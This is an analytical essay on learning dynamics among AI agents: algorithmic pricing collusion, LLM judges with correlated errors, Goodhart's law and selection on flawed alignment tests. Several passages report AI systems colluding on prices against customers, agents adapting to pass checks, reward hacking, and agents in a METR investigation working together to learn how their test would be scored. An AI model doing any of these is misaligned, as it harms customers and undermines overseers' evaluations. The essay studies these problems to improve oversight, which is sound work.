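The replicator equation can describe learning as well as copying. In a simple learning rule that the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, an agent keeps its agreements with probability p. After each meeting, it moves this probability towards whatever it just did, by a step proportional to what it earned. If keeping earns u on average and breaking earns v, the expected change in p is

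θ × p(1 − p)(u − v)

where θ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. This has the same form as the replicator equation, with one agent's probability of keeping in place of the share of keepers in a population.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) lists several learning rules for which theorists have found this link, all for agents that don't remember earlier moves. Deliberate experimentation adds a term that works like mutation in biology. The mathematics is much harder for agents with memory, and Calvano and colleagues knew of no result for the kind of algorithm they used.

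Even when the equation applies, it matters whom the agents learn with. Suppose agents start with probabilities of keeping spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If they meet at random, their partners keep only half the time, so all of them learn to break. If each agent always meets the same partner, a pair that starts with probabilities p and q learns to keep if

p² + pq + q² > p + q

About 26% of pairs meet this condition, so the population ends up as a lasting mixture of pairs that keep and pairs that break. The equation and payoffs are the same in both cases, but with fixed pairs, a researcher can no longer predict the outcome from the overall share of keepers.

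Modern AI models also depart from the equation because a neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so what it learns in one can alter its behaviour in others. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, took a remedy that worked in a replicator model and tested it in simulations where a single network with shared weights learned. By the end of training, the remedy had still not worked in about half of the simulations that used plain gradient ascent and in all of those that used the popular Adam method.

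### Learning that never settles

The pairs above all settle on keeping or breaking, but learners in other games may never settle. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who each had 50 possible moves and learned to favour moves that had done well. Depending on the settings, the players' strategies could cycle or change chaotically. In the most irregular case, a player used a move heavily for a short time and then almost never for a long time.

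*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reproduces this for two players and finds that such behaviour becomes more likely as players are added. When players have opposed interests, the complex behaviour takes the form of cycles or chaos, while players with shared interests may have many possible resting points. Keepers and breakers are closer to the shared-interest case. Small games can also be unstable. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos with just two players and two actions each.

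A better learning rule would not remove the problem in every game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Milionis and colleagues proved in 2023 that in some games, no rule that determines the players' next strategies from their current ones leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point.

These results come from mathematical games, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* leaves open whether real players learn in this way. The results still give researchers a reason to check whether a simulation has settled. If it is still cycling after 1,000 rounds, the final share of keepers depends on when the researcher happened to stop.

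### Pricing algorithms that learn together

Pricing is the best case for comparing simulated learners with deployed software, because researchers have evidence on both. The concern is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high together without communicating.

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that repeatedly chose among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the price a monopolist would charge. Each firm used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. The table had an entry for every price the firm could charge after every pair of prices in the previous period, which makes 15 × 225 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updated one of them:

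new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and relied more on their estimates over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and treated a session as finished when neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

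On a scale where competitive profit is 0% and monopoly profit is 100%, the firms averaged 70% to 90%, depending on the settings. Markets with four firms still reached 56%. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, and they could communicate only through prices. Algorithms with no memory of earlier prices priced almost competitively. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting.

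Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and also found high prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, prices averaged 0.67. When they then switched learning off and matched agents with partners from other pairs, the average fell to 0.13, although every agent had gone through the same kind of training.

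They also doubt that the agents punish undercutting in any useful sense. An agent cut its price after its partner raised prices, much as it did after an undercut. When the researchers paired agents with a program that kept its price high until it was undercut and then punished the agent forever, 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods. Against the usual partner, a single undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had argued. But the best available plan, which could include repeated undercutting, would have raised an agent's profits by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the agents had stopped experimenting and never discovered that they could earn more.

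The keepers in the ten-round example punish any partner that cheats them, so one row of a payoff matrix can describe them. These pricing agents don't fit into such a matrix, because an agent can earn different amounts with two partners that charge the same price if it trained with only one of them.

### Learning time

At a typical setting, the simulated firms needed 850,000 periods to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that petrol prices in Germany change about once an hour, and at that pace 850,000 periods would take 97 years.

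Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, that other algorithms learn faster, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. To test the last idea, they also gave trained agents new partners, but let them keep learning. The profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. That recovery still took tens of thousands of periods, which is more than a year if prices are set hourly.

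It's also unclear whether firms use anything like these algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and describes research in which collusion broke down when trained agents moved from their training environment to the market.

High simulated prices may also be temporary. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that in one class of pricing games, Q-learning agents without memory should reach competitive play if they explore enough, though this can take extremely long. If a simulation stops too soon, the high prices can be mistaken for the final result. Whether high prices are temporary or permanent may not matter much to customers, since a market can change completely before the algorithms reach competitive play.

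### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how margins, the difference between a station's retail price and the wholesale price, changed. Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

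No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four pricing behaviors, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain the method in a summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the behaviors changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations did. Better-run stations might both adopt the software and earn more, so the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

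The estimated effect differs between versions of the work. Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15% overall, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% for the same small markets in its announcement of a talk by Ershov. The working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), estimated 9% overall and 38% in markets with two stations.

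The working paper also checks the simulations' prediction that margins shouldn't rise immediately if algorithms have to learn to keep prices high. Margins started to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. But a year has 8,760 hours, about 1% of the 850,000 periods in the simulation. If the stations' software did learn to avoid undercutting, it learned much faster than the simulated firms or started with useful training.

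The stations also responded to price changes differently from the simulated agents. After adoption, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but its response to price increases didn't change. The simulated agents cut their prices in response to both. An agent with a fixed rule to match every cut would behave like the stations, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the software learned anything. The year's delay is harder to explain with a fixed rule, unless station owners changed their settings during that time.

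So prices rose in both the simulation and the field when competing sellers all used algorithms. The reason remains in dispute, because outsiders can't see how the software works. Clark and Ershov say it's also unknown whether competing stations bought the same product, in which case a shared supplier might have coordinated their prices. The size of the effect can't be compared, because the simulation's 70% to 90% measures how close sellers came to monopoly profits, while the field data measure margins.

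### People and language models as competitors

In many markets, some sellers still set prices themselves. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study this case mathematically. In their model, N sellers compete for customers who always choose the lowest price, and the AI agents have settled on strategies that can keep prices as high as the maximum of 1. One seller then goes back to setting prices by hand. Collina and colleagues assume that this person does about as well over time as the best single price would have done. If the seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most about

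(ln N + 1) / N

The figure is 0.06 with 100 sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.85 with two, so collusion can largely survive in a small market.

This result assumes that the AI agents' strategies don't depend on who has switched to manual pricing. If the agents can adapt to the switch, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. Someone who simulated only agents that don't adapt might conclude that a few human sellers are enough to protect customers. The German finding that margins rose only where every station adopted fits the version without adaptation better, but those markets had only two or three sellers, where the model predicts the weakest effect.

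Agents based on language models may avoid the long learning period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues of whether such agents reach high prices without instructions to collude. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), they do, possibly faster than algorithms that learn by trial and error.

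Keppo and colleagues then tested what happens when the agents differ. They told agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, to maximise profits over either a long or a short period, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
| Two LLM agents, one with less market data | 7% |
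| A patient LLM agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient LLM agent and a Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

The Q-learning agent's ability to learn made some difference to the price, but neither version produced stable collusion within 1,000 periods. The mix of agents mattered more, although pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly reduced prices, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A simulation in which every seller uses the same model and instructions may therefore overstate collusion, but not every difference between sellers reduces it.

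### When a fixed strategy is good enough

Some deployed agents change little while in use. For example, a company may test a pricing program, freeze it and release it. Willis and colleagues, who had language models write strategies as code, argue that fixed code is safer because developers can reject a dangerous strategy before anyone uses it. The code can still respond to everything that has happened in a game, and it fails to adapt only in situations that its rules don't cover.

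They used these strategies to simulate groups of up to 256 agents, which would have been much more expensive if a model had chosen every move. When users copied successful peers, groups of four scored between 57% and 91% across the three games tested, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). Groups of 64 scored between 4% and 23%, and agents with selfish instructions took over, even though the agents' strategies were fixed. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that fixed strategies limit how far their results generalise, and suggest that future work let agents revise their strategies during play.

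Language models that choose each move afresh can also behave as if they followed a fixed rule. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and asked them to contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target of 120 units, there was a stated risk that a catastrophe would destroy all their savings. Reaching the target is worthwhile only if that risk is above 50%. At 10%, an agent keeps 36 units on average if nobody contributes, but only 20 if everyone contributes an equal share of the target.

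Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, even though there was nothing to prevent. For these models, a simulation with the fixed rule "contribute an equal share" would have predicted behavior in self-play quite well.

But the rule stayed fixed only with one prompt and one kind of partner. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and told the agents that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units. In games with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what the four equal-share models contributed, and the level of risk explained very little. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round. One Qwen agent among five Gemini agents made the group miss its target in 19 of 30 games, although groups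 of only Gemini agents never missed it.

### Equal guarantees, unequal results

The 10% threshold in ten-round meetings depends on agents taking advantage of repetition. In CoopEval, a comparison of ways to support cooperation, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models do this. Tewolde describes the work in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. Six models played the same games under different mechanisms, which let agents meet repeatedly, see a record of their partner's past behaviour, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts that moved payments between them.

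In theory the mechanisms are equally good. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can sustain that outcome among self-interested agents. In practice they performed very differently. The table gives average scores, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, and then the scores after the researchers simulated copying with the replicator equation:

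| Mechanism | All models equally common | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | |
| Reputation (longer chain of records) | 0.227 | |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the agents still have to find it. Tewolde suggests that contracts worked best because they make the new incentives explicit, while agents have to interpret a record of past behaviour. The agents with the longer record did worse than those with the shorter one. He cautions that the comparison covers one or two versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system might do well.

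The last column supports using fixed strategies for some purposes. With repetition, copying alone raised cooperation from a middling level to almost full, because models that did badly became rare. But this assumes that users can see which models earn more and that developers don't change the models in the meantime.

### Switching learning off

Researchers could settle much of this by running the same agents with and without learning. In the running example, they could let several hundred LLM agents play ten-round meetings, with users copying successful agents. Keeping should die out if 5% of agents start as keepers and spread if 20% do. In one version the agents would lose their memories after every meeting, in another they would retain them, and in a third the researchers would also replace the model behind some agents halfway through. If all three versions produce the same result from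 both starting points, a model with fixed strategies is good enough to predict which strategy spreads.

The researchers should then give the agents new partners, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. If cooperation survives, it is a trait of the individual agents, and a payoff matrix can describe it. If it collapses, it depended on particular pairs or groups.

For pricing, researchers need access to the software. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities find out which pricing software each petrol station uses, and Calvano and colleagues note that authorities can demand a suspected algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. A supplier could also run a field experiment by freezing its software in randomly chosen towns and letting it continue to learn in others. If margins rose equally in both groups of towns, learning during use couldn't be the cause. If they rose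 only where the software was still learning, that would be far stronger evidence that learning raises margins than the year's delay in Germany.

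## Linear proxies and correlated errors

All the tests proposed so far require someone to count the keepers. In a deployed system, the operator has to count them using a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the quantity they care about. To tell keepers from breakers, the operator could use an automatic check that reads the record of each agent's deals and passes or fails the agent.

### From a pass rate to a share of keepers

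Suppose the check passes 95% of keepers and 20% of breakers. If a share x of the agents are keepers, the pass rate is

0.95x + 0.20(1 − x) = 0.20 + 0.75x

An operator who sees 75% of agents pass can solve for x and get 73%. That is above the 67% threshold, so keeping should spread.

If breakers adapt until 60% of them pass, for example by sending a polite confirmation after every deal they break, the pass rate becomes 0.60 + 0.35x. The same reading of 75% then means that only 43% of agents are keepers. Keeping is dying out, but an operator using the old formula expects it to spread. The trend can also mislead, because the pass rate rises from 65% to 75% if the share of keepers falls from 60% to 43% while breakers learn to pass.

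Adaptation also makes the check less precise. With 100 randomly chosen agents, a 75% pass rate has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. The resulting standard error for the estimated share of keepers is 5.8 points under the old formula and 12.4 under the new one. Even an operator who knew exactly how the breakers had adapted would need more than four times as many agents to get the same precision.

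### Scores as multiples of the truth

Apart from a constant and some sampling error, the pass rate here is a fixed multiple of the share of keepers. Modellers often assume something similar about the scores of individual agents. A linear proxy has the form

M = kG + error

where M is the score, G is the true quantity, k is a fixed number, and the error is random and unrelated to G. If everything is normally distributed, and M and G are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then an agent with score m has an expected true value of

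ρm

where ρ is the correlation between score and truth. With ρ = 0.8, an agent that scores 2 standard deviations above average has an expected true value of 1.6, and the actual values scatter around that with a standard deviation of 0.6.

This assumption is convenient because a higher score always means a higher expected value, and a modeller can represent a whole evaluation system with one number. But it only works if the relationship is linear, the errors are unrelated to the true values, and ρ stays the same once people start acting on the scores.

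### Benchmarks with hidden weights

Dave and colleagues use a linear scoring model in their simulated market for AI evaluation. Each company's AI has a true level in six capabilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each benchmark has a hidden weight for each capability, and a measurement is the weighted sum of the AI's levels plus normally distributed error. The published score is the highest measurement so far, which departs from a linear proxy because it favors measurements with errors that raise the score. After ten measurements of an AI whose capabilities haven't changed, the published score is on average too high by 1.5 standard deviations of the measurement error.

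Users' satisfaction also depends on the true capabilities, weighted by what each group of users needs. Dave and colleagues compare each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the users whose needs best match that benchmark. They model a private benchmark mainly as its public version with slightly different weights. Its score therefore differs from the public one by the sum of each capability times the change in its weight, while users get the same product.

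The three benchmarks whose gaps widened under privacy, in all ten LLM-driven runs, were Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. Clinical Reasoning puts 65% of its weight on knowledge, and the private version moved some of that weight to reasoning. Companies had become stronger in reasoning, which counted for more across the benchmarks as a whole. If only these two capabilities counted, an AI with 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge would score 0.57 with 65% of the weight on knowledge and 0.61 with 45%, although it would be no more useful to a clinician.

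Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers made benchmarks private but kept the weights the same, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. In the rule-based runs, changing the weights applied to the same final capabilities accounted for 93% to 96% of the shift, so changes in companies' investment explained very little of it. The list of exceptions is less certain, because the clinical and legal gaps never widened in rule-based runs when the researchers included a benchmark of specialist knowledge from the start. Still, the model shows that a score can be perfectly linear in every capability and mislead users simply because its weights differ from theirs.

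### Ten measures worth less than two

An operator who distrusts one check can average several, but this helps much less if the checks make the same mistakes. Let each of n measures have an error with variance 1, and let any two errors have correlation c. The sum of the errors has variance n from the individual errors, plus c for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

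(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

Averaging n measures with independent errors divides the error variance by n. If each pair of errors has correlation c, the n measures are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With c = 0.5, ten measures are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1/c, which is 2.

| Correlation of errors | 3 measures | 10 measures | 100 measures |
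|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The same formula applies to the agents being checked. If the results of 100 agents correlate at 0.1 because many of them run on the same model, they provide only as much information as about nine independent agents. The standard error on the share of keepers then rises from 5.8 points to 19, which is too large to distinguish 73% from 60%.

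### Language models that share mistakes

Many automatic checks use a language model as the judge, so it matters how often different models fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. These percentages can't be used as values of c in the formula, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, while c describes how far their failures coincide.

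*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. It also found that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Part of the reason, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself.

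*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured c directly. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous questions explain only some of the correlation, since the nine judges were equivalent to just 2.7 independent ones even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

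A panel of judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it did better than any single judge in it.

An obvious remedy is to combine models from different families, meaning groups of related models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two checks wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim with probability

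p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the running example, where each check passes 20% of breakers, a breaker gets past two independent checks 4% of the time. With c = 0.5, it gets past both 12% of the time.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models across families reduced c from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, joint errors rose slightly. For two checks that each pass 20% of breakers, the formula gives a similarly small reduction from the same drop in c, from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each check's error rate with c still at 0.36 would reduce joint errors to 4.2%. An operator would therefore do better to look for more accurate checks than more varied ones, at least at these error rates.

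### Beliefs selected by a test

Operators also use scores to decide which agents to keep, and this can change what the scores mean. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studies this with a simulated population of AI models. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", pieces of information that influence what it does. Each belief has a test signal (its effect on the model's alignment test score) and a true value (its effect on the world). Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative, so the term doesn't imply intent to deceive.

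In each generation, the program scores every model by averaging the signals of the beliefs that the test questions activate. It then draws parents at random, favouring models with high scores regardless of their true value, and in the simplest version copies them exactly.

Eicher first drew signals and values from a normal distribution with correlation ρ, as in a linear proxy, and ran each setting 50 times. With ρ = 0, the average true value ended at −0.028 and 34.7% of beliefs were deceptive. With ρ = 1, the average true value ended at 0.398 and no beliefs were deceptive. Both outcomes improved steadily as ρ increased. But the average test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 across these settings, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't have told the best case from the worst.

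Selection itself made matters worse when the test was uninformative. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

which is 25% for ρ = 0 and 10% for ρ = 0.8. The rise from 25% to about 35% at ρ = 0 came from favouring positive signals regardless of value.

Next, Eicher changed the distribution. Beliefs now came from three clusters:

| Cluster | Average true value | Average test signal |
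|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The test separates neutral beliefs from the others, but benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average score. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. When 30% did, the average true value ended at about zero.

The 10% figure covers members of the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% figure covers every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, so the first result is not a tripling. Neutral beliefs have an average value of 0.1, and ordinary variation puts some of them below zero. Part of the 31.8% was therefore present before any selection.

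Eicher then added mutation, which randomly replaces some of the beliefs a model inherits. Under strong selection, this raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Only some forms of better testing helped. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value by 0.06 when Eicher tried it alone. Gradually raising the correlation between signal and value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both measures with mutation raised true value by 0.12 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points. Eicher concludes that test scores also improved, but the paper's statistics show no significant change.

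Eicher argues from this that evaluators need several remedies at once, but the study didn't test them in pairs. The rise in correlation is also programmed in, so the simulation can't show how evaluators would achieve it. Eicher acknowledges that the model treats beliefs as separate items whose effects add up, and that the starting distributions may be unrealistic. The 31.8% is not an estimate for any real AI model. The more useful finding is that the outcome depends strongly on the correlation and the shape of the distribution, neither of which an evaluator can determine from the test scores.

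### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. High scores are partly luck, so high scorers' true value is, on average, lower than their score. With ρ = 0.8, the top 1% of agents score an average of 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, but their true value averages 2.1. This happens with every imperfect proxy, and the formula ρm already accounts for it.

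In extremal Goodhart, very high scores come from unusual situations where the normal relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure doesn't hold. For example, an agent with ten thousand successful deals and no complaints may have been trading with copies of itself.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a score without changing what made it correlate with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Likewise, an operator who tells every agent to send polite confirmations might raise the pass rate without making any agent more reliable.

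Finally, in adversarial Goodhart, agents with other goals exploit the proxy, as the breakers did when they learned to pass the check. According to the 2022 paper, its models were probably too weak to do this. That assumption is no longer safe, since the agents METR investigated in July 2026 ran large joint projects to find out how their test would be scored.

A check can also deteriorate without any agent learning anything. If a population starts with equal numbers of keepers and breakers, and the operator removes every agent that fails the original check, keepers become 83% of those left. A second round raises this to 96% if the check's errors are random each time. But if the same agents pass every time, the second round removes nobody and keepers stay at 83%. The pass rate is then 100%, which the operator's old formula converts into an impossible 107% share of keepers.

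### Rare, large errors

How far an operator can safely push selection depends on how common very large errors are. In the following illustration, true values and ordinary errors are normal, with ρ = 0.8. One agent in 1,000 also has a faulty record that adds 10 standard deviations of true value to its score, whatever its quality. These faults only lower the overall correlation from 0.80 to 0.78, but they completely change what happens at the top:

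| Agents selected by score | Average true value without faults | Average true value with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Top 1% | 2.13 | 1.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.69 | about 0 |

The top 0.1% consists almost entirely of agents with faulty records, so the strictest selection does no better than picking at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the population average as the cutoff rises. With light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, that average keeps rising as long as there are better options to find. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open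 reward models, which rate answers during chatbot training, looked mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If the variables are normal and the true value varies more than the error, stricter selection still raises true value, but the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected agents falls towards zero. In the example without faulty records, this correlation is 0.8 among all agents and 0.38 among the top 1%, because the top agents' scores are so similar. A falling correlation is therefore not by itself evidence that selection has broken the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go together with low true value, and selection pushes true value to its minimum.

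### Selection within a familiar range

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how a proxy can fail and how it can remain useful. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under a "base policy", the ordinary behaviour people had in mind when they chose the measure. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. But autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone else waited. Optimising the proxy also made the true result worse than under the base policy in the four other settings tested, which included insulin dosing and a chatbot.

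They then penalised the cars for entering situations that were rare under the base policy. On the true measure, where higher is better, the base policy scored −2.28, training on speed without the penalty scored −57.38, and training on speed with it scored −1.15. Training directly on the true measure scored −0.93, so penalised training on the flawed proxy achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement over the base policy. This is a best case, because the researchers reported the penalty strength that did best on the true measure, which a real operator usually can't see.

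Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true improvement, measured in standard deviations:

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

Here r is the correlation under the base policy and D measures how far the new behaviour is from the old. With r = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1, the true improvement is at least 0.5 if D = 1. If D = 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true result may have got worse. The guarantee does not cover behaviour that never occurs under the base policy.

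A modeller can defend a linear proxy when selection is weak and stays within a familiar range. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in training. Early on, a higher proxy reward goes with better answers, but strong optimisation later pushes the model towards unusual answers that the evaluator can't judge well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an agent pursuing an imperfect proxy can improve on the present situation if its capabilities are sufficiently constrained, and calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

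I find one gap in this defence when it comes to populations.

Weak selection adds up over generations. In Eicher's simplest simulation, stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed where it ended, with a final true value between 0.17 and 0.23 at every strength. In the replicator equation, a variant with a small constant advantage also takes over eventually. The total selection since someone last validated the proxy therefore has to stay small.

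### Testing a proxy in deployment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that not every proxy becomes harmful, but argues that people need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures it will guide. For the check on keepers, an operator could pick agents at random, including some that failed it, and have people trace their deals in full. About 50 confirmed breakers would distinguish a 20% pass rate from a 60% one, because the standard error is 6 or 7 points. The operator would have to repeat the audit once the check is used to decide which agents stay, because an earlier audit would find 20% and miss the adaptation.

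Operators could test whether selection is the cause by running a trial across separate marketplaces. In a randomly chosen half, they would remove agents that fail the check, and in the other half they would only record the results. If breakers' pass rate rises only where failing agents are removed, the linear formula isn't safe at that strength of selection. Auditors should also compare true reliability at different score levels, particularly the highest, because the overall correlation can fail to reveal a few very large errors.

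Gorbett and colleagues offer a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. An operator asks two judges, in separate conversations, whether an agent delivered before the deadline and whether it delivered after the deadline. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if both judges accept both claims, they share an error. But the test misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low count of shared contradictions doesn't show that their errors are independent.

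Testing the result about private benchmarks requires data from real users. Researchers could score the same AI models on public and private versions of a clinical benchmark, and ask clinicians who haven't seen the scores to rate the models in their daily work. If the private version favours models with strong general reasoning, but clinicians don't rate those models any higher, then making the benchmark private has widened the gap in practice too.

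## Payoffs that nobody knows

Even an operator who can count the keepers exactly needs to know the payoffs to tell whether there are enough of them. Researchers rarely know what a deployed agent earns by keeping or breaking an agreement, so they put a guess in the payoff matrix. The agents and their users may not know either. A researcher's wrong guess only makes the calculated threshold wrong, but users' wrong beliefs change the actual threshold, because users copy agents that appear to earn more. For example, if cheating a keeper pays 3 but users believe it pays 3.5, keepers need to make up 80% of the population instead of 67%. Users may also see no difference in payoffs at all, like the people in Anthropic's marketplace who got worse prices without noticing.

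### One wrong entry

Here is what happens to the threshold if the researcher has only the payoff for two keepers wrong:

| What a keeper earns from a keeper | Threshold share |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 57% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 80% |
| 3.1 | 95% |
| 3 or less | keepers can never spread |

An error of 1 in a single entry can remove the tipping point. Near the original payoffs, a small error in what either type earns from a keeper moves the threshold about twice as far as the same error in what it earns from a breaker. If all four entries could be wrong by up to 0.5, the threshold could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

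### Estimating the payoff table

In some situations the payoffs are too complicated to write down but a program can simulate them. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, the method that Wellman and colleagues survey, uses such a program to fill in the table. They demonstrate it with three bidders in a series of three auctions:

1. Choose the strategies. Each bidder works out how much the next item would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids 30%, 50% or 70% of that.
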